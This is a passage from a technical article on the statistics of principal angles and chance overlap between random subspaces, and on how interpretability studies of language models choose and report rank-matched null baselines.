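The same steps with a minus sign give a largest angle near 90° − (β − α). For the two rank-1,000 subspaces, each arcsine is 29.6°, so the smallest angle between them is about 31°, even though the subspaces are unrelated. A researcher who found two directions this close in a real network could easily mistake them for a shared concept.

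Aubrun describes the special case where both subspaces have half the dimension of the space, so c1 = c2 = 1/2. The edges are then 0 and 1, and the Wachter density becomes 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). Substituting x = cos²θ gives a constant density in θ, so the principal angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°.

The angle between two random lines in a plane is also exactly uniform, but the angles are not uniform in the dimensions between. For two random planes in four dimensions, one of their two angles, picked at random, is about 57% more likely to lie near 0° or 90° than near 45°. The distribution approaches uniform again only as d grows. Aubrun derived this limit using free probability, a theory of large random matrices, and could not find the distribution of the angles in earlier work. Wachter's law had already described the cosines of these angles, as canonical correlations, four decades earlier.

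### How close the closest pair comes

At low rank, the edge formula slightly underestimates the typical smallest angle. For k1 = k2 = 10 and d = 4,096, each arcsine is 2.83°, so the formula gives 84.3°, while the smallest angle between a typical random pair is about 85°.

The discrepancy arises because the Wachter density falls to zero at its upper edge λ₊, so with 10 squared cosines there are usually none just below it. Near the edge, the density grows like the square root of the distance from it, so the expected number of squared cosines within δ of the edge is proportional to k1·δ^(3/2). This number is about one when δ is of order k1^(−2/3), so the gap between the edge and the largest squared cosine shrinks slowly, like k1^(−2/3).

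Johnstone's paper supplies the correction. It first puts the largest squared cosine on a logit scale,

w = log(cos²θ₁ / (1 − cos²θ₁)),

which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Then (w − μ)/σ approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a skewed bell curve that Tracy and Widom found in 1996 as the limiting law for the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix. Its median is −1.27, its 95th percentile is 0.98 and its 99th is 2.02. In the notation for subspaces, the centring and scaling are

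μ = 2·log tan((φ + γ)/2),

σ³ = 16 / [(d − 1)²·sin²(φ + γ)·sin φ·sin γ],

where sin²(γ/2) = (k1 − ½)/(d − 1) and sin²(φ/2) = (k2 − ½)/(d − 1).

The half-angles γ/2 and φ/2 are the two arcsines of the edge formula, with ½ subtracted from each rank and 1 from the dimension. These adjustments reduce the approximation's error from order k1^(−1/3) to order k1^(−2/3).

For ranks of 10 in 4,096 dimensions, γ/2 = φ/2 = arcsin√(9.5/4,095) = 2.76°. This gives μ = 2·log tan(5.52°) = −4.67 and σ = 0.141. The median of w is −4.67 − 1.27 × 0.141 = −4.85, so the median squared cosine is 1/(1 + e^4.85) = 0.0078, and the angle is 85.0°. Other percentiles follow in the same way:

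| Two random rank-10 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions | Angle |
|---|---|
| Angle whose squared cosine is the average, k/d | 87.2° |
| Smallest angle, median | 85.0° |
| Smallest angle according to the edge formula | 84.3° |
| Smallest angle, closest 5% of pairs | below 84.1° |
| Smallest angle, closest 1% of pairs | below 83.6° |

Only about one random pair in ten has a smallest principal angle below the edge, 84.3°. A researcher who treated the edge as the typical chance value would therefore underestimate how unusual a measured angle such as 84.5° is. The edge is also slightly too lenient as a threshold for a 5% significance test.

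Johnstone's theorem assumes that the ranks grow in proportion to d, so the approximation may be inaccurate for ranks as low as 10 in 4,096 dimensions. However, the corresponding Tracy–Widom formula for a single Wishart matrix, which is the natural limit for low ranks, also gives 85.0°. The paper's simulations also support the approximation. In 10,000 draws corresponding to two rank-5 subspaces in 15 dimensions, 95.9% fell below the predicted 95th percentile. For two planes in six dimensions, 96.6% did. *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (Johnstone, 2009) recommends the approximation, at least for initial screening, as a replacement for the extensive tables that the exact distribution had required.

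### The largest angle

The largest principal angle has a different chance distribution, and for two random subspaces of equal rank k ≤ d/2 Absil and colleagues give it exactly:

P(θₖ < t) = K · (sin t)^(k(d−k)) · ₂F₁((d−k)/2, 1/2; (d+1)/2; sin²t·Iₖ),

where K = Γ((k+1)/2)·Γ((d−k+1)/2) / [Γ(1/2)·Γ((d+1)/2)], Iₖ is the k × k identity matrix, and ₂F₁ is a hypergeometric function of a matrix, a kind of power series that software can evaluate. They checked the formula against 100,000 random three-dimensional subspaces of a seven-dimensional space.

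The factor (sin t)^(k(d − k)) mostly determines the probability. Its exponent is the number of independent ways to tilt a rank-k subspace, and the largest angle is small only if none of those tilts is large. For k = 10 and d = 4,096, the exponent is 40,860. The hypergeometric factor increases with t, and the whole expression equals 1 at 90°, so the probability is never more than (sin t)^40,860. The largest angle is typically about 89.8°. It is below 89° in fewer than one random pair in 500, and the chance that it is below 80° is less than 10^(−270).

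A largest angle near 90° is therefore expected by chance at low rank, but it can also occur when two subspaces share most of their directions. Suppose two rank-10 subspaces share nine directions and are otherwise unrelated. Their largest angle is the angle between two random lines in the remaining 4,087 dimensions, which is typically 89.4°. Sharing nine of ten directions lowers the largest angle by less than half a degree but raises the normalised overlap from 0.002 to 0.9.

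Some software nevertheless returns only this angle. In the numerical computing program Octave, the function subspace(A, B) computes the largest principal angle between the column spaces of A and B. A researcher who uses it to look for shared concept directions will get values near 90° almost regardless of what the model has learned.

The largest angle suits problems in numerical analysis, where the aim is usually to recover an entire subspace and missing a single direction counts as a failure. For subspaces of equal rank, its sine is the greatest possible error, for a unit vector, from using one projector in place of the other. Absil and colleagues wanted to know how often a random starting subspace lies close enough to the solution to guarantee that an algorithm converges. *Beyond Singular Value Gaps in Randomized Subspace Approximation* (Wang and Townsend, 2026) studies how well a random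 sketch of a matrix, made by multiplying it by a random matrix, captures the matrix's leading directions. Its exact law for the largest angle includes that of Absil and colleagues as a special case. The largest angle is less suited to questions about shared concepts, where a single shared direction may be the finding.

### Comparing two datasets

Much of this theory comes from canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of variables measured on the same samples. The ambient dimension there is the number of samples. For example, the activations of two networks on the same 500 prompts span two subspaces of a 500-dimensional space, and each network's width affects the chance-level angles only through the rank of its activation matrix.

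If the two sets of variables are independent and the samples are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero, both subspaces are uniformly random. The canonical correlations then follow the Jacobi ensemble with d equal to the number of samples. Researchers usually subtract each variable's mean first, and Johnstone shows that this only reduces d by one.

Ranks are often a large fraction of d in this setting, so chance correlations can be very large. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated 500 samples of two sets of variables, one of 100 and one of 150. All the variables were independent and normal, so the true correlations are zero. With c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.3, the Wachter distribution has a mean of 0.30 and runs from 0.01 to 0.75, and their histogram of the squared sample correlations follows it. The largest correlation, before squaring, is about 0.86. Someone used to correlations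 between two single variables would take that as overwhelming evidence of a link.

With fewer samples, the two subspaces can be forced to intersect. Suppose two layers of width 4,096 both have activations of full rank on 5,000 tokens. Their ranks add up to 8,192, which is 3,192 more than the 5,000 dimensions available, so at least 3,192 of the canonical correlations equal 1, even if the layers come from unrelated networks processing unrelated text.

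Unlike in activation space, correlations among the variables of one dataset don't affect the null here, because mixing the variables by any invertible matrix leaves their span unchanged. A dataset in which a few directions carry nearly all the variance has the same chance distribution as one with equal variance in every direction, as long as the analysis keeps all the variables. Dependence between samples does affect the null. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that their test for independence works only if the samples are close to independent, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not. Five hundred tokens from a few documents carry less information than 500 separate prompts, and their chance correlations are likely to be higher than the formula predicts. Researchers can also estimate this null from the data by shuffling which sample in one dataset is paired with which sample in the other.

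Bykhovskaya and Gorin test the theory on financial data by comparing ten years of weekly returns for 80 stocks from industries that follow the business cycle and 80 from industries that do not. With roughly 520 weeks, the upper Wachter edge is at a squared correlation of about 0.52. The bulk of the histogram closely matches the Wachter curve. Bykhovskaya and Gorin interpret the correlations beyond the edge as real links between the two groups.

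Rice uses mutual information to measure how much the daily returns of eight carbon-intensive industries reveal about those of four financial industries. Mutual information is the sum of −½·log(1 − x) over the squared correlations x. For unrelated industries, the theory predicts an average of 0.0660 nats (a unit of information) in each window of about 250 days. When Rice shifted one group's returns in time to break any real link, the average was 0.0653. Returns are not normally distributed, so the agreement suggests that the prediction can still be accurate when its assumptions are not fully met.

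Real links can also hide inside the chance distribution. Suppose that exactly one pair of directions in the two datasets has a true correlation t, and everything else is independent. Rice, drawing on earlier work by Bao and colleagues, gives the condition for the top sample correlation to rise above the Wachter edge when ranks and sample size are large:

t⁴ > c1·c2 / [(1 − c1)(1 − c2)].

For two datasets with 100 and 150 variables and 500 samples, the threshold is t = 0.57. With a true correlation of 0.5, the top sample correlation is about 0.86, the same as with no true correlation. A true correlation of 0.7 raises it only to 0.88. The top sample correlation is a poor estimate of the true correlation on either side of the threshold, and a chance-level value does not show that the datasets are unrelated.

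## How chance overlap grows with rank

Researchers usually choose how many directions to keep in a concept subspace, and this choice sets the chance level. Each direction added to a random subspace B captures, on average, another 1/d of the squared length of any unit vector in A. The expected total overlap therefore rises by k1/d for each direction added to B, and by k2/d for each direction added to A.

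As rank grows, the overlap between the closest pair of directions increases more than the average overlap, because it is the best match among all pairs. A typical unit vector in A has a projection onto B of length about √(k2/d). Choosing the unit vector in A with the longest projection adds roughly √(k1/d) to this length when the ranks are moderately large but small compared with d. The largest cosine is then about √(k1/d) + √(k2/d), or 2·√(k/d) when both ranks equal k.

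### A growth law for each summary

The mean cosine is about 0.85·√(k/d) when k is large but still much smaller than d. Under these conditions, the histogram of the cosines approaches a quarter circle of radius 2·√(k/d), and the mean of such a histogram is 4/(3π) times its radius.

| Summary | Chance level at equal small ranks | Effect of quadrupling the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Total overlap | k²/d | × 16 |
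| Mean squared cosine (normalised overlap) | k/d | × 4 |
| Mean cosine | about 0.85·√(k/d) | × 2 |
| Largest cosine | about 2·√(k/d) | × 2 |

Two random lines have only one principal angle, and its cosine averages about 0.80/√d. For subspaces of rank k, the mean and largest cosines can each be written as a coefficient times √(k/d). As k grows, the coefficient for the mean rises only from 0.80 to 0.85, while the coefficient for the largest rises from 0.80 to 2. That second rise is slow, so 2·√(k/d) somewhat overestimates the largest cosine at ranks like 10 or 16.

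Chance overlap depends on whether the score is the mean cosine or the mean squared cosine. For two random rank-4 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the mean cosine is about 0.026 and the mean squared cosine is 0.001, so a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of more than 25. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) specifies that its overlap score is the mean cosine, not the mean squared cosine. Feucht and colleagues avoid the problem by also computing their mean cosine on 1,000 random pairs of subspaces.

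Scores that weight some directions more than others follow a different rule. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads using cosine similarity between whole matrices, without orthonormalizing them first. For two randomly initialized heads of dimension h in a model of width d, the expected score is approximately h/(d + h + 1). With h = 128 and d = 768, this is 0.143, which matches a simulation. The k/d rule would give 0.167. The score is lower because a random matrix stretches some of its 128 directions more than others, making them equivalent to only about 110 equally weighted directions.

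### From rank 1 to rank 1,000

The laws for the total overlap and the mean squared cosine are exact at every rank, but those for the mean cosine and the largest cosine assume that k is small compared with d. At higher ranks, the Wachter distribution supplies the mean cosine and the edge value of the smallest angle. In 4,096 dimensions:

| Rank of both subspaces | Total overlap | Mean squared cosine | Mean cosine | Smallest angle (edge) |
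|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | – |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 0.042 | 84° |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.024 | 0.13 | 72° |
| 500 | 61 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 49° |
| 1,000 | 244 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 31° |

The edge formula does not apply to rank 1, where the only angle is typically more than 89°. At high rank, the law for the largest cosine becomes inaccurate. At rank 1,000, 2·√(k/d) is 0.99, which implies a smallest angle of 9° rather than the correct 31°. The law for the mean cosine stays more accurate, since its constant only rises from 0.85 to 0.87.

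As rank grows, the smallest angle between two random subspaces becomes small enough to look meaningful long before the subspaces fill the space. Two unrelated rank-600 subspaces, each spanning about 15% of the available dimensions, contain a pair of directions, one in each, that are only 45° apart.

While the mean rises a thousandfold down the table, the spread around it hardly changes. Dividing the standard deviation of the total overlap by k gives, for equal ranks,

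standard deviation of the normalised overlap ≈ √2·(1 − k/d)/d.

In 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two random subspaces has a standard deviation of 0.00034 at rank 10 and 0.00026 at rank 1,000. Chance overlap is high for high-rank subspaces, but it is also very predictable.

If A has rank 10 and B has rank 1,000, the mean squared cosine is still 0.24. But all ten angles now lie between about 58° and 63°, because A has few dimensions in which to find a direction close to B. The smallest angle thus depends heavily on both ranks, unlike the mean squared cosine.

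### When the subspaces must intersect

Together, A and B span k1 + k2 dimensions minus the dimension of their intersection, and this cannot be more than d. The intersection therefore has dimension at least k1 + k2 − d, which is why at least that many of the cosines always equal 1. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are two planes in three dimensions, so they have to meet in a line.

Two subspaces must share directions once k1 + k2 exceeds d, and for random subspaces the edge formula for the smallest angle reaches 0° at k1 + k2 = d. Two rank-3,000 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions share at least 1,904 directions, each with a squared cosine of 1. The other 1,096 angles are the same as the angles between the two orthogonal complements, the sets of directions perpendicular to each subspace. Each complement has rank 1,096, so these angles have an average squared cosine of 1,096/4,096 = 0.27.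 The average over all 3,000 angles is then 0.73, which is again k/d.

The k/d rule therefore needs no adjustment for forced intersection. The smallest angle, on the other hand, becomes useless, because it is always zero.

### Spans of sparse-autoencoder directions

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called decoder directions, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each decoder direction corresponds to one meaningful feature. But if they train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds, many of the directions differ. The two sets of directions could still span the same subspace, which researchers can check by computing the principal angles between their spans.

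Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on nine models. In the middle layers they studied, one direction carries 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance, and the features that reconstruct it differ between training runs. For each run, they selected the decoder directions most aligned with this dominant direction, using a cutoff of five times the median alignment. They then compared the span of these directions in one run with the spans in four others and averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles.

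The cutoff selects very different numbers of directions: 455 in GPT-2, where d = 768, but only 114 in Pythia-6.9B, where d = 4,096. The chance levels differ accordingly. Delisle and Tan report them next to the scores, and the last three columns below follow from the two numbers:

| Model | Rank in the reference run | Observed | Chance | Difference | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
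| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.075 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.068 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.290 | 1.9 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.276 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.340 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
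| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.317 | 8.7 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 9.4 | 0.25 |

The corrected score is

(observed − null) / (1 − null),

where the null is the expected score by chance. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two human raters, has the same form. The null here is the isotropic one, but the formula works with any other, including one estimated from permuted labels.

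The correction changes the order of the models. GPT-2 has a far higher raw score than Pythia-6.9B, 0.683 against 0.274, but a slightly lower corrected score, 0.22 against 0.25. The three models with the highest raw scores have the three lowest corrected scores. Their raw scores are high mainly because their selected directions span more than half of a small activation space.

Forced intersection accounts for much of GPT-2's score. Two rank-455 spans in 768 dimensions share at least 142 directions, which alone contribute 142/455 = 0.31 to the normalised overlap. Leaving out the 142 forced cosines lowers both the observed and null averages, but it multiplies 1 − observed and 1 − null by the same factor, 455/313, so the corrected score is 0.22 either way.

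Delisle and Tan's selection rule could also create some overlap by itself, because it picks directions that lean towards the same dominant direction in every run. But one shared direction adds at most 1/k to the normalised overlap, which in Pythia-6.9B is 0.009, small compared with the excess of 0.245. A more serious concern is that every run trains on the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. The isotropic null doesn't account for this, so even the corrected scores may overstate how well the runs agree.

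Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied a similar question with 96 sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and found that the unstable features concentrate in a region of activation space that recurs from run to run. By their measure of effective rank, this region takes up about 0.6 of the space, compared with about 0.8 for the stable features. Two random subspaces that each span 0.6 of the dimensions would have a normalised overlap of 0.6 by chance.

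Other evidence in the paper depends less on this baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on. If the unstable features pointed in unrelated directions in each run, the classifier would not transfer.

### Significance and effect size

At high rank, a significance test can rule out chance even when the overlap is only slightly above it. For two rank-455 spans in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the normalised overlap is about 0.0008. GPT-2's overlap exceeds chance by 0.091, which is more than 100 standard deviations, so the isotropic null cannot explain it. A score of 0.60 would also be about ten standard deviations above chance, but its corrected score would be only 0.02.

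The difference, the ratio and the corrected score all measure the size of the excess, but a different model ranks first on each. Gemma-2-9B has the largest difference, Pythia-6.9B the largest ratio and Llama-3.1-8B the largest corrected score.

The difference is easy to interpret, but it cannot exceed 1 − null. This maximum is 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Pythia-6.9B, so two identical subspaces would appear less similar in GPT-2. The difference works well for comparing scores with similar chance levels, such as scores from different layers of one model at a fixed rank.

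The ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap has a maximum of 1/null, where null is the chance overlap. This maximum is 1.7 in GPT-2 and 34 in Pythia-6.9B, but the ratio can be much larger at low rank. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an overlap of 657 times chance for persona subspaces, which corresponds to a normalised overlap of 0.513. Subspaces for writing style have a normalised overlap of 0.801, or about 1,025 times chance, and the highest possible ratio is 1,280. The comparison is clearer in normalised overlaps than in ratios.

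An overlap many times the chance level is good evidence that subspaces are not random, but it is a poor guide to how similar they are. Sharma and colleagues resampled their training prompts, estimated each behaviour's subspace again and measured how well the new estimates agreed. The average overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. These values are 663 to 1,464 times the chance level, yet two estimates of the same rank-2 subspace in Mistral-7B had only a third of their squared length in common on average.

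The corrected score makes comparisons between ranks fairer, but its accuracy depends on the null, and it is especially sensitive to errors in the null when the subspaces nearly fill the space. At rank 730 in 768 dimensions the null is 0.95, so an error of 0.01 in the null changes the corrected score by about 0.2. At low rank the corrected score is almost identical to the raw score. It doesn't measure sampling error at any rank. The most useful report includes the raw score, both ranks, d and the null, so that readers can calculate all three effect sizes.

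### Padding a subspace with noise

A researcher who keeps too many directions pads the subspace with noise. Suppose two concepts in a 4,096-dimensional activation space share a plane exactly and have nothing else in common. If the researcher keeps k directions for each, and all but two of them are random, the expected scores are as follows:

| Directions kept | Raw score | Chance | Ratio | Corrected |
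|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 2,048 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.0024 | 83 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 1.8 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 1.03 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.244 | 1.005 | 0.002 |

The raw score falls at first as rank grows, because noise dilutes the shared plane. It rises again after about rank 90, because the noise in one subspace overlaps more and more with the noise in the other. The raw score is higher at rank 1,000 than at rank 10, even though the real relationship is the same and much harder to detect. Someone looking only at raw scores could wrongly conclude that the concepts share most of their structure in the minor directions.

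The corrected score falls roughly as 2/k because the shared plane makes up less of each subspace as the rank k grows. Multiplying the score by k estimates the number of shared directions. The estimate is 2.0 at ranks 2, 10 and 100, and falls only to 1.8 at rank 500 and 1.5 at rank 1,000. This count is more informative than an average for claims about how many directions two concepts share.

Padding only the larger subspace with random directions leaves the corrected score unchanged on average. Let x be the normalised overlap of A with a larger subspace B of dimension k2, so that a fraction 1 − x of A's squared length lies outside B. Adding m random directions to B, from the d − k2 dimensions it does not cover, captures on average a fraction m/(d − k2) of what was outside. This multiplies both 1 − x and 1 − null by (d − k2 − m)/(d − k2). The corrected score equals 1 − (1 − x)/(1 − null), so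 this factor cancels.

For example, suppose A has rank 2, B has rank 10 and their normalised overlap is 0.5. Padding B to rank 1,000 raises the expected raw score to 0.62 and the null from 0.002 to 0.24. The difference between the raw score and the null drops from 0.50 to 0.38, and their ratio drops from 205 to 2.5, but the corrected score stays at 0.50. This stability is the best argument for using the corrected score when one subspace is much larger than the other.

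Some studies deliberately enlarge one subspace. *Eigenvector dynamics* (2012), which examines how a matrix's eigenvectors move when the matrix changes, compares an original subspace with a perturbed one of a different dimension. Its benchmark is a pair of random subspaces with those same dimensions.

Padding can also happen by accident. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* describes some matrices with a nominal rank of 4 that the analysis software assigned a rank of 16, because saving them at low precision had introduced rounding errors. The paper warns against treating measurements on these matrices as measurements of rank-4 subspaces. For random subspaces, raising the rank from 4 to 16 quadruples the expected mean squared cosine and roughly doubles the mean cosine. Checking the stored matrix's singular values before computing angles would reveal the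 problem.

### A study that varied the rank

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* varied the rank in two experiments. In one, the researchers projected the weight changes from fine-tuning onto the leading directions of the earlier weight change from safety or alignment training, keeping between 1% and 99% of the possible directions. The share of their squared size that remained after projection rose linearly with the rank, as the k/d rule predicts for random subspaces. Projecting onto random subspaces gave about the same share.

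In fine-tuning on maths problems, the part of the change inside the leading directions improved accuracy more than an equally large part inside random directions. Measuring overlap alone would have missed this difference. Chance-level overlap therefore does not show that a subspace is unimportant to the model's behaviour.

The other experiment compared activations on maths prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each dataset. The researchers varied the share of the total squared activation that each subspace had to capture, rather than fixing its rank. They plotted the overlap beside its chance level, max(k1, k2)/d, and found it was consistently above chance. In some models the overlap was high even for the few leading directions, while in others it became clear only once the subspaces captured a larger share.

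The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts, which the paper presents as evidence against a separate subspace for harmful content. Rank may explain part of this result. A varied dataset needs more directions than a uniform one to capture the same share of squared activation, so different pairs of datasets have different chance levels at the same setting. A pair that includes the most varied dataset would have a higher raw overlap even if its subspaces were random. Correcting the scores for chance would make the comparison fairer, although at the highest settings both the raw score and the chance level approach 1, which makes the correction unstable.

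*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) plots all the principal angles between two subspaces alongside those between random subspaces of the same dimension. The two subspaces come from the output scores of OLMo-1b, a small open model, for 10,000 text openings combined with ordinary continuations in one case and nonsense in the other. They overlap much more than the random subspaces do. Unlike an average, the full set of angles also shows whether the excess overlap comes from a few shared directions or from slight alignment across all of them.

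Chance overlap is negligible at very low ranks, even as it grows. Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one category of refusal from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the model's preference for refusing shifted. As they raised the rank from 1 to 3, the average shift in the targeted category doubled from 2.1 to 4.2, while the shift in other categories grew from 1.2 to 5.1. The expected overlap of random subspaces rises only from 0.0003 to 0.0008 over these ranks, which is far too little to explain the growing shift in other categories.

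## Simulated random subspaces of matched rank

Studies of language models usually estimate the chance level by simulating random subspaces with the same ranks as the measured ones, rather than using a formula. Any chance distribution whose random subspaces have the measured ranks is called a rank-matched null. In the simplest version, the subspaces are drawn uniformly, so the simulation estimates the isotropic null and should agree with the formulas wherever they exist.

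### The procedure

Suppose a study has measured subspaces of ranks k1 and k2 in a d-dimensional activation space.

1. Fill a d × k1 matrix and a d × k2 matrix with independent standard normal numbers.
2. Apply any step that the real analysis applies to its vectors, such as subtracting their mean.
3. Orthonormalize the columns of each matrix to get U and V.
4. Find the singular values of UᵀV and compute exactly the summary that the study reports.
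5. Repeat these steps N times and sort the scores.
6. Read off the average and a quantile. For an overlap score this is usually the 95th percentile. For an angle it is the 5th, because small angles mean more overlap.

If b of the N random scores are at least as extreme as the measured one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). Adding one to both b and N counts the measured pair as a possible draw and keeps the p-value above zero.

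The same draws can also be used to test the code. Two random rank-16 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have an expected mean squared cosine of 16/4,096 = 0.0039, and the average over 1,000 draws should match this to within about 1%. If the matrices were mistakenly filled with numbers between 0 and 1, the average would be about 0.064.

### When to simulate and when to calculate

The k/d rule gives the exact average of the mean squared cosine. Simulation is more useful for statistics that have no such simple rule, such as the mean angle, the mean cosine at low or unequal ranks, or the number of angles below 60°. It can also account for how a researcher chose which result to report. If a study reports the highest overlap across 32 layers, each draw can consist of 32 random pairs, with only the highest overlap kept.

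Some scores depend on the activations as well as the subspaces, so their chance level can't be calculated from d and the ranks alone. Park and colleagues used one such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether projecting the same activations onto two subspaces arranges the examples in a similar way. To estimate the chance level, they replaced one probe subspace with 32 random ones and got values up to about 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the two real subspaces. The random subspaces were almost perpendicular to the probe subspace, but the projections could still be correlated because real activations are correlated across many directions.

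Formulas work better than simulation far out in the tail. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large for a study that tests many pairs. For example, 51 concepts form 1,275 pairs. If only one of those pairs truly overlapped, it would need a p-value below about 0.00004 to remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The Tracy–Widom approximation for the smallest angle can give p-values that small because it isn't limited by the number of draws.

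### Baselines in recent language-model studies

Park and colleagues computed their 88.7° baseline from 100 simulated pairs of subspaces, and their method shows why the simulation should copy the real analysis. Adding the same vector to every answer option's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves a probe's prediction unchanged, so they subtract the mean weight vector before computing the subspace. The weights for four options then span at most three dimensions. Park and colleagues centred the random weights in the same way, which keeps the random subspace uniformly distributed but reduces its rank from four to three.

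We can check the 88.7° by hand. At low rank, the cosines behave like the singular values of a 3 × 3 standard normal matrix, scaled by 1/√d. The singular values average about 1.42 before scaling, so in Llama 3.1 8B, where d = 4,096, the mean cosine is 1.42/64 = 0.022, which corresponds to a mean angle of 88.7°. Without centring, it would be 88.5°. Individual random pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.3° around the mean, so the 60° to 80° that the study found in the middle layers is far outside the null distribution.

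Four centred vectors span only three dimensions, so a routine that returns four orthonormal columns will fill the fourth with rounding error. Park and colleagues avoid this by keeping only directions whose singular values exceed a small tolerance.

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for subspaces that each control one variable, such as the starting month. When they replaced the part of an activation inside the subspace with the same part from another prompt, the model answered as if the other prompt's month had been in the original prompt. The best subspaces had rank 8 for months and weekdays and rank 14 to 16 for hours and ordinary addition.

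Their baseline is the mean cosine over 1,000 pairs of random rank-16 subspaces, which should theoretically be near 0.053. They plot the measured values but don't list them. For the variable that holds the answer, the overlap between tasks rises well above the baseline around layers 16 to 20. In other experiments, they locate the addition at layer 18.

A rank-16 baseline does not match every pair in the study. The expected mean cosine is about 0.037 for two rank-8 subspaces and 0.058 for one of rank 8 and one of rank 16. The unequal pair has the highest chance level. Its mean squared cosine is the same as for two rank-16 subspaces, but its cosines vary less, so their mean is closer to their root mean square. These differences are too small to affect the study's conclusion, but they could matter in a smaller activation space.

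Matching the ranks is essential when the ranks vary widely. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how three models with 4,096-dimensional activations (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) add and multiply numbers of up to two digits. They estimated subspaces for 108 concepts, such as an operand's units digit or a carry, from the average activation for each value of the concept. The subspaces had a median rank of 9 and a maximum of 199.

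For each pair of concepts, the researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks and found the fifth percentile of the smallest angle. They counted two concepts as overlapping only if their smallest angle was more than 10° below that percentile. For two rank-9 subspaces, the fifth percentile is about 84.4° by Johnstone's approximation, so the concepts' smallest angle had to be below about 74°. Two random rank-199 subspaces typically have a smallest angle of about 65°. If the researchers had used a 74° threshold for every pair, they would have counted unrelated high-rank subspaces as overlapping.

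The 10° margin is a sensible way to require more than statistical significance, although its effect on the required cosine varies with rank. It raises that cosine from about 0.10 to 0.27 at rank 9, and from about 0.43 to 0.58 at rank 199. Even with this margin, 78% to 91% of concept pairs passed, depending on the model and task.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) added a reference that does not rely on simulation. They trained small one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no shared tokens. For each language, they averaged the activations for each possible answer and kept the top eight directions. In models trained only on addition, the subspaces for the two languages had a mean cosine of 0.944. The mean cosine over 2,000 pairs of random subspaces was 0.211, which agrees with theory.

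This chance level is high because the activation space has only 128 dimensions and the score is a mean cosine. If the score were the mean squared cosine, its chance level would be k/d = 0.0625.

The additional reference compares the same language across independently trained models. If the task or the architecture pushed answers into particular directions, these models would overlap more than random subspaces. The average overlap was 0.216, practically the same as the random value, and it was between 0.208 and 0.224 in the study's four other training conditions. The close match between languages therefore arises within each model's own training. That match could still partly reflect directions that many variables in a model share, because neither reference compares two unrelated variables inside one model.

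Riemenschneider and Frank also repeated the measurement between languages at other ranks, but they report the random baseline only for rank 8. At rank 32 the measured value was 0.931, almost the same as at rank 8. But the Wachter distribution gives a chance level of about 0.44 at rank 32, so the excess over chance is smaller.

Sharma and colleagues needed the simplest simulation because they measure overlap by the mean squared cosine. They drew 15 random rank-2 subspaces at each layer and confirmed that the average overlap matches k/d. Fifteen draws are enough to check an average but not to estimate a 95th percentile.

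| Study | d | Ranks | Draws | Score | Chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 3,584 and 4,096 | 3 | 100 pairs | Mean angle | 88.7° | 60°–80° in middle layers, near 90° later |
| Feucht and colleagues | 4,096 | 8–16 (baseline 16) | 1,000 pairs | Mean cosine | 0.053 (theory) | Well above chance (plotted only) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 4,096 | Median 9 | 1,000 pairs | Smallest angle | 5th percentile 84.4° at rank 9 (theory) | 78–91% of pairs over 10° below the 5th percentile |
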